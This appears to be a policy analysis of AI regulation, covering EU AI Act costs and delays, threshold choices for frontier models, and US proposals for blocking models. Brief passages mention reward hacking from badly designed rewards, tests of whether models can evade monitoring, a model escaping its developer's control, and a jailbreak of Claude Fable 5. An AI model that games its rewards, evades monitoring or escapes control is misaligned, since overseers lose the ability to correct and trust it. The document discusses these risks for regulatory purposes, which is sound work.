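Estimates of what the Act will cost a company range from about €6,000 to €400,000, mainly because they measure different things. In 2021 the Commission's impact assessment put the cost of the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000. A study done for the Commission by consultants and researchers had put it at about €29,000 a year for the same system, or 17 percent of its value. The €29,000 estimate is for a company that does none of the required work already, while the Commission's lower estimate takes into account that firms would do some of the work anyway.

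The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally skeptical of technology regulation, published the €400,000 figure as the most a small firm with one high-risk system might pay. The figure includes the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch, which the Commission's study had put at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Researchers who had worked on that study objected that many firms already have such a system. They also rejected the think tank's estimate of €31 billion for the whole economy over five years, because it applied the 17 percent to far too much AI spending.

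The dispute is partly about how many products a firm is assumed to sell. At the top of the range, a company pays about €400,000 in the first year for its quality system. That is €40,000 per product for a company with ten high-risk products, but the full €400,000 for a start-up with one. Both figures can be right, and an average understates the cost to single-product firms, which are the most likely to give up.

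More recently, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributed to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Like the others, this estimate is a forecast, and it can't yet be checked against actual costs because no company has had to meet the high-risk requirements. Forecasts of compliance costs also tend to leave out time spent waiting, which has been one of the heaviest burdens for medical devices.

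### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. It came into force six days before the rules for the listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months, and the rules for AI in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028, a delay of a year. The Omnibus did not postpone the bans on certain uses, and it added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

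The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment systems. The standards organizations missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, counts one finished standard and describes the rest as still in development. Adam Leon Smith's *What happened* attributes the late standards to the complexity of the subject, requirements that no existing standard covered, the standards organizations' limited resources and an unusually large committee that had to reach consensus. So Europe was short of experts to write the tests as well as to carry them out.

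The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management but not the requirements for the AI system itself, such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a maker who follows the standard is presumed to meet the quality management duty. Makers of facial recognition and of some regulated products may check their own systems only if they follow standards that cover all the requirements for the system itself. Until those standards exist, these makers would have to go to a notified body. Late standards therefore give assessors more work and make each assessment harder, because an assessor without a standard has to decide what counts as accurate enough.

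To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two organizations writing the standards, decided that they could publish a draft without a final vote if the public consultation went well, and deal with any comments in the next version. That may be reasonable for a standard that makers need urgently, but it means publishing some known faults. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) adds a complaint about openness. A standard that decides whether a product may go on sale works much like a law, but the public can see less of its drafting.

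The Omnibus is also meant to prevent a repeat of the device shortage. Where a product law allows it, an organization can apply once to become an assessor under both that law and the AI Act. Bodies that already assess products may assess the AI in them for now, if they meet certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. That is only six months before the rules for those products begin, and designation under the device regulation took years. Each body will also be authorized by type of technology, with a separate code for newer kinds such as AI agents, so a maker could find that none of the many designated assessors is authorized for its system.

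Another change removes duplicate checks. The Commission must identify cases where a product law already protects people as much as the AI Act does, and can then limit the AI Act's requirements. Machinery has moved almost entirely to its own law, which will gain matching AI requirements, and the Commission's December 2025 proposal would do something similar for medical devices. If the protection is equal, removing the duplicate checks is as sensible as dropping the second laboratory for gas heaters.

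Notified bodies must accept a simplified form for small firms' technical documents, and many of these firms can use a simpler quality management system. Some of the relief extends to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The form could also shorten the queue a little, because many device applications arrive incomplete. But a small firm's hiring software can treat applicants as unfairly as a large firm's, so the relief is proportionate only if it reduces paperwork without reducing testing.

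### Was the delay proportionate?

The case for delay is that starting on time would have made the rules more expensive and less protective. A company that guessed at the requirements in 2026 might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president responsible, said the aim was to have the supporting tools ready, not to retreat from the rules. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original date was practically impossible to meet.

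Opponents answer that people turned down for jobs or loans by faulty software will go without the Act's protection for another 16 months. When the Commission announced its plans for digital law in November 2025, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions condemned them as a rollback of fundamental rights. Companies can also carry out several of the duties without a European standard, such as keeping records of what a system does and assigning someone to oversee it.

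Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the Omnibus delayed the requirements but otherwise made mostly cosmetic changes. If she is right, companies will face the same excessive requirements in 2027.

The argument for delay is strong where a maker needs an outside assessor or a missing standard, and weaker for the simple duties, which the EU could have started on time. The Omnibus also lets AI companies wait until the end of 2027 without doing anything in return, whereas device makers had to apply for their certificates to get more time. The dates are at least fixed now. The Commission had wanted them to depend on when the standards were ready, which would have left companies unsure when to prepare. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on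 another extension, though the history of the device regulation gives them some reason to hope for one.

The longest-lasting loss of protection may come from an exemption that was in the Act from the start. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this covers the type and model, so a company that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version for years without meeting the requirements. The delay gives companies 16 more months to launch such systems, and the exemption then gives them a reason not to improve them, as American law did for the owners of old coal plants. Software changes more often than power plants do, so many systems will probably lose the exemption fairly soon. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, regardless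 of design changes, but has no end date for systems sold to private employers and banks.

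## Whether approval fits frontier AI, and which models to cover

The EU's high-risk rules depend on an AI system's purpose, such as sorting job applications. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, has no single purpose for an assessor to examine. The same model can write software, advise a chemist and answer a company's customers. Some politicians and AI executives have therefore proposed something closer to drug approval.

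In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell examined whether the conditions that make approval work for medicines also hold for frontier AI, and most did not hold well. Since then, some have come closer to being met and others have moved further away.

### An identifiable product and identifiable firms

Patients take the same molecule that the drug company tested and the regulator approved, so the experience of thousands of them is evidence about one product. But a developer or customer can change what a finished AI model is able to do by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning) or connecting it to software that lets it run programs and search the web (scaffolding). Someone then has to decide whether the altered model needs new tests, which is the kind of decision that went wrong with the 737 MAX.

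Deciding which models to cover is harder now than in 2024 because developers have since released models that reason before they answer and often do better when given longer to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that developers can run dozens or hundreds of small models together on one task, and that nobody should assume such a group is safer than one large model. Testing a single model may therefore miss much of what people will use.

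New versions also arrive faster. *Certified Safe* assumed that each developer would release a new generation every one to two years. In 2026 Anthropic released new models on June 9, September 22 and November 9, according to Willison (2026) and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentator's blog post.

The developers are easier to identify than the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. Far more companies build products on these models, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that these companies may change the safeguards without knowing much about how the developer trained the model. Licensed doctors and pharmacists control how people use an approved drug, but AI has no equivalent profession.

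### Tests that measure risk, and outsiders who can see them

Drug regulators can count liver damage and deaths, but nobody has comparable records of the disasters people fear from AI. Testers can look only for dangers they have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this limit to the stress tests of financial firms before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Testing methods have improved. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in success between the two groups shows how much the model helps. Some developers also specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without safeguards. But METR, an organization that evaluates models, reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting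 harder to measure.

Drug regulators see trial results at about the same time as the company. Banks face even closer supervision, with more than 60,000 government examiners in the United States. AI developers in 2024 mostly decided for themselves what to disclose, and some did not fully document their own tests.

By late 2026 outsiders could see much more, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to go further by embedding evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal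 risk teams.

The redactions matter less for approval than the fact that Anthropic could choose whether to give METR access. METR saw the evidence even though the public could not, and the FDA and the FAA routinely keep companies' secrets. But a drug company cannot refuse to give the FDA its trial data and still expect approval.

Outsiders also need to know when a company is developing a new model. Carpenter and Ezell thought the companies that supply computing power might notice, because training takes so much of it. They would be less likely to notice a smaller training run among a company's other work. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. At that ratio, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> would need about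 20,000 chips for the same period, or 4 percent of OpenAI's stock.

Anthropic recently said it had moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see when training began.

### Enforcement at home and abroad

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could take a leading model off the market quickly. Three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both to comply with Commerce Department export controls. It restored access on July 1, after the department lifted the controls. An approval regulator would need the same power, although this decision was not about test results. The power works when a model runs on the developer's own servers, but it would do little about a model people had already downloaded.

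A model can also be dangerous before release because a thief could copy and use it, whereas a drug that fails its trials does no harm in storage. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before training as well as before release.

Foreign developers limit what any one country's approval can achieve. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. On that reasoning, holding back American models would also slow Chinese ones, and the United States could regulate alone without losing its lead. Even so, American approval would only postpone the danger if a Chinese developer released an equally dangerous model some months later.

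Carpenter and Ezell considered enforcement one of the two greatest obstacles to approval. The other, perhaps more important, was the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They suggested that governments could start with lighter rules and learn from them, as the United States did with medicines. A 1906 law allowed officials to remove medicines already on sale, three decades before the FDA could keep a new one off the market. They acknowledged that this approach has a serious flaw if the worst harms arrive while governments are still learning.

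### The *Certified Safe* design

*Certified Safe* sets out in detail how approval could work, adapting the FAA's process for certifying aircraft. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. A developer would need this new agency's agreement to move from each stage to the next.

A developer would first report how much computing power it planned to use. Below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the model would normally need no further approval, though the regulator could require it for a smaller model with an unusual design. Above that level, the developer would need permission to train. Its application would describe the model's design, training data and intended use, the training timeline, safety measures, and protections against theft.

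The most unusual part of the application is the developer's forecast of the model's abilities at several points during training, with a range of error for each. The regulator would set the required precautions based on this forecast. The developer would have a reason to forecast accurately, because it would pay for unnecessary protection if it predicted too much and could have to pause training if it predicted too little. It might still prefer a low forecast if a pause was unlikely or would do it little harm.

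During training, the regulator would monitor progress and write a list of requirements for lawful release, while the developer planned an experiment to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A successful model would receive a "deployment card" stating how the developer could release it, along with instructions for keeping it safe. The regulator could later order a recall.

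Requiring approval before training addresses theft and secret internal use, which a check before release comes too late to prevent. But the regulator would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. *Certified Safe* allows for starting with approval before release and adding approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves. That order also makes sense for proportionality, because the regulator could first compare developers' forecasts with the abilities of finished models.

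Aviation is a less reassuring precedent than *Certified Safe* suggests. The paper cites a figure of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, which excludes the 737 MAX crashes because they happened on foreign airlines. *Certified Safe* also acknowledges that nobody yet has a comprehensive list of safety requirements for AI, or reliable experiments to show that a system meets them. Without those, the regulator would have to rely mostly on its own judgment at the later gates.

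*Certified Safe* lists regulatory overhead among the five major challenges it identifies. Better algorithms could bring more firms and models into the process than the regulator could handle. The paperwork could keep out small companies. The author also worries that a slow process could cause the United States and its allies to lose their lead in AI.

Delay is especially damaging in this industry because an AI model's advantage may last only months, whereas a drug's patent lasts for years. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The FDA review that *Certified Safe* describes takes 6 to 10 months, which could use up such a lead entirely. If every leading developer had to wait equally long, they would mostly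 keep their relative positions, and more of the harm would fall on users and on firms competing with foreign developers.

### Thresholds based on computing power

The overhead depends largely on how many models need approval. Suppose that reviewing a model costs *k*, including delay, that a dangerous model would cause harm *L*, and that the review would prevent a share *r* of that harm. Covering the model is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds

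*k* ÷ (*rL*)

With invented figures of $50 million for *k*, $10 billion for *L* and one half for *r*, the chance would have to exceed 1 percent for the requirement to be worthwhile. A $1 million screening test that reliably picked out the models needing full review would be worthwhile at any chance above about 0.02 percent. A cheap requirement can therefore cover many more models than an expensive one.

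Regulators cannot observe that chance directly, so they use the amount of computation in training as a substitute. A compute threshold covers only models whose training used more than a set number of operations. A standard approximation is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

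Laws in California, New York and the EU all use compute thresholds, though none of them requires approval before release.

| Law | Training compute | Company size | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2027 |
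| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | None | August 2, 2025 |

The EU threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk that a developer can contest, and the Commission can also designate models that used less computing power.

Developers can calculate where a model falls relative to these thresholds before training starts. But a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate guide to ability as algorithms improve. If better algorithms divide the computing power needed for a given ability by *g* each year, an ability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 10<sup>26</sup>/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. At *g* = 3, it takes about two years to fall below 10<sup>25</sup>. As an example of such progress, *Certified Safe* notes that the best model of 2021, with 280 billion parameters, did worse on a widely used knowledge test than a model from late 2023 with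 7 billion.

As a fixed threshold ages, it can burden harmless models as well as miss dangerous ones. Cheaper chips let more companies afford to train ordinary models that exceed the threshold. Critics made this complaint about SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the bill's sponsors responded by adding a second condition that training must cost at least $100 million.

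Changes in training methods have made the problem worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below 10<sup>26</sup>. Transformer reports that GPT-5 used less computing power than the previous model in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. This was partly because of a temporary chip shortage, so later models could still use more.

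The clearest evidence came on December 4, 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. His colleague Sam McCandlish said some of these models had advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, notes that the figures include the training done after pretraining. A reply to the post points out that, because Kaplan said "most", Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

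A compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> probably misses several of the most capable models of 2026. McCandlish said that relying on it had also left the "Hugging Face" incident, a hacking case involving OpenAI, AI agents and a site where developers share models, outside regulation. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, which weakens the claim that they can easily check whether a model meets a compute threshold.

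Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he has not seen their figures. The lower threshold would cover more models now, but at *g* = 3 it would offset only about two years of progress.

It is also unclear which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the work of an older model that generated training data for a new one. A developer close to the line could lawfully choose the method that gave the lower total. It could also rely more on having the model think longer after release, which uses computing power that a training threshold doesn't count. Developers would do much of this anyway to save money, so regulators could rarely call it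 evasion.

### Thresholds based on capability

A threshold could instead depend on what a model can do, which would be the most direct measure of danger and would not become outdated when algorithms improved. But nobody can know a model's abilities for certain before training it, so a capability threshold fits approval before release better than approval before training.

It also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring the model under regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive perverse because the public relies heavily on the developers' own research into those abilities. A regulator could instead require developers to test their models regardless of what they expected to find. Small developers would then have to pay for tests just to learn that their models were exempt, unless another threshold excluded them first.

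In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. He intended the limits to control the pace of development, but a regulator could use the same number as a threshold. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomed OpenAI's disclosure of its figures but observed that they differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The large gains between those models came mostly from later training.

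Kaplan raised the same objection and compared loss with a combined capability score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A threshold at a loss of 0.88 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that limiting pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want, so developers could make their models less safe by avoiding the threshold this way. He preferred a combination of measures, including capability scores after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring,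 and resident outside auditors.

### Regulating large developers instead

Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than models. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Ball co-wrote the proposal before joining the White House science office.

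They compare AI developers with banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI is more like banking because a developer keeps changing, monitoring and protecting its models after release. Some risks also do not come from any one model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

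Regulating the company also avoids much of the argument about what counts as a new model. The developer would report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in everything it was training, storing or running. It would also report any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

An obvious way to avoid a spending threshold is to split the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one, and that a split would be easy to notice among so few firms. Relabeling spending so that it doesn't count could be harder to detect. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, where they consider which uses of computing power improve AI capabilities. They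 would rather count too much than too little, and note that counting all of a company's work would be simplest. For a spending threshold, that would bring in companies that spend heavily on AI products but train nothing near the frontier.

Whether a threshold is based on spending or revenue also affects which developers it covers. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could spend billions while staying under California's $500 million revenue line, but a spending threshold would include it.

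The more serious objection is that dangerous models may come from smaller companies. If the cost of reaching a given ability fell by two thirds a year, an ability that cost $1 billion to reach would cost about $37 million three years later. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large developers might then not be enough, though they think it would still be necessary for the newest risks. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, beyond making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

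| Threshold | Lawful ways to stay outside it | Who may bear needless costs |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Train more efficiently, or rely on computing power after release | Makers of large but ordinary models |
| Capability | Test less, or avoid looking for listed abilities | Small developers that must test to prove they are exempt |
| Company size | Stay just under the line, or classify spending differently | Large companies whose models are well behind the frontier |

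Because these thresholds have different weaknesses, combining them should work better than using any one alone. Regulators could require companies above a certain size to open their records and test their models, including small and modified ones. The test results could then determine which models need full approval, so that a large company would not wait months to release a harmless one. A compute threshold could cover small developers that attempt unusually large training runs.

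A combined system would still need to define when a developer must ask for approval. It could require approval for the major decisions that Ball and Ramakrishnan would make developers report, but the developer, like Boeing, would often be the first to judge whether a change was substantial. The regulator would therefore have to audit a sample of the changes developers considered too small to report.

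## Who could block an AI model under current US proposals

No American law requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, but the Commerce Department forced two leading models off the market for 18 days in June 2026. Members of Congress and one of the models' developers have since drafted rules for when the government may remove a model from the market. Of the main proposals, only the American AI Security Act would make developers wait for a review before releasing a model.

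| Measure | Must release wait? | Who could stop a model | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | No | Nobody | Early access for up to 30 days |
| Export control directive of June 12, 2026 | No, it hit models already released | Commerce Department | Lifted after 18 days |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Depends on the court |
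| American AI Security Act (bill) | Yes | National Security Agency | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 |

### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of how well a model can hack. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or create rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer cannot appeal a decision, but it can decline to take part.

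Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the access period was 90 days in an earlier draft. Much of the testing was already happening. By May, five large developers had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the center had completed more than 40 assessments, which cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking.

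The order therefore adds little delay, but it could easily miss a dangerous model because a developer can refuse to take part. The threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so a model good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not meet it.

Keeping the test questions secret makes some sense, since a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker. The FAA publishes its procedure for certifying airplanes, and this is not generally seen as making them easier to sabotage. Officials finished the voluntary AI framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had not published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points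 out that the companies that had read it were the big ones, while open-source developers had largely been left out.

### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after the order disclaimed any power of preclearance, the government restricted two models that were already on sale. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a directive on June 12 to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch off both models for everyone.

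The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Amazon engineers had reported one, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company added that the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

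This account comes from a company defending its own product, but there is no official account to compare it with. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) had to infer even the legal basis. The most likely one is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license. The department has mostly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and it had never issued one this broad.

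On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reports.

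Nobody outside the dispute can tell whether this was a false rejection. If Anthropic is right, its customers lost the models with no gain in safety, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things and stayed on sale. If officials knew of something worse, they were right to move fast, and the directive did take effect the same day. An approval process would normally settle this by comparing test results with a published standard, but the government published neither the results nor a standard. Just Security adds that without broader safety rules, the department may have no option but to send more private letters like this one.

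### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) would replace such letters with a procedure. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, and its five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill groups companies into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

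| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; register; pay for a yearly outside audit |
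| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

None of these duties requires a developer to get anyone's approval before releasing a new model. A developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model. The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own safety plan, though a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these plans.

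The verifier has a harder job because it must judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

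Read literally, the bill's definition compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so a model can pass without safeguards that are well worth their cost. Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits and carries a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so the benefits are 20 times as large and the model passes. Now suppose a safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, 50 times its cost. Britain's ALARP duty would plainly require the safeguard, but the bill's definition would not, because the model already passes without it. The Under Secretary might be able to fix this through the minimum requirements for safety plans.

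The verifier sends each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. This guards against what happened at Boeing, where the employees who checked designs for the FAA apparently never told the agency about the alarming simulator test. The company then has 14 days to say what it will do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier has 7 days to say whether that is enough.

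Under the bill, a company could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to answer. But the bill sets no fine for a company that answers on time and says it plans to do very little. The Under Secretary would have to specify in regulations when a correction is required.

As with Europe's notified bodies, the company chooses and pays its verifier. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it passed fall short, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. However, the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim can prove willful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary for anyone to enter the business, since one disaster could bankrupt a small testing firm. But there will be only a handful of very large developers, so a verifier that loses one customer could lose much of its income.

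The reporting schedule is another weakness. Anthropic now releases new models every few months, so a report every six months could come long after the release of the model it describes. Verifiers must report within seven days if they find that new capabilities have invalidated an earlier finding, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time. Even so, this part of the bill is much more likely to allow the release of an unexamined model than to delay a safe one. It also cannot create a queue like Europe's, because no release depends on a certificate.

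### Emergency orders

The bill allows a model to be blocked only when something has gone wrong or is about to. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. He must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but he can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and he must rule within 30 days of the request. After that he can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it indefinitely if he makes a new finding each time.

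Every order must describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting it. Congress gets a copy within three days. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation can mean up to ten years in prison.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Before then, courts may review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. For up to 45 days, the developer would be arguing its case before the official who blocked its model, or someone he appointed. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end without any judge reviewing it. Under such an order, Anthropic would at least have learned what the government was worried about and what the company had to do.

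Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act also says that no other federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Whether this would prevent a repeat of June depends on the reason officials give. If they cite a smaller danger, or simply say that foreigners should not have the model, they could arguably still use export controls, so the bill would restrain officials most when they claim the gravest danger.

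Coverage also has gaps. Emergency orders apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that number but not lower it. According to Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer. Because the upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

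### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The draft turns the company's June proposals, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), into legislative language. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework's rules cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. The rules would therefore cover a laboratory that spends enough on research even if it sells nothing.

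Under the bill described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would have to test their models, publish the results and let outside evaluators review them regularly. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on what they found. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours.

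Under Anthropic's proposal, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model, and every other agency would lose the power to suspend one. The judge would need to find a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds but a longer list of dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's proposal would seem not to cover a model that helped someone make nerve gas.

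Baker Botts notes that the leading laboratories have disclosed no incident that caused damage on this scale. The threshold could still be useful, because it applies to risk rather than to harm already done. The word "imminent", which the FRONTIER Act also uses, is a bigger problem. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that about 15 more could follow if nobody fixed the design. A lawyer could still have argued that no particular crash was imminent, yet the second came within five months. Danger from AI is even harder to call imminent, because it often depends on someone who has not yet decided to misuse the model.

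Anthropic has an interest in the law it drafted, which would bind the company and forbid what the government did to it in June. The draft also softens a position the company had taken the same month. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes it as opposing any federal override of state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

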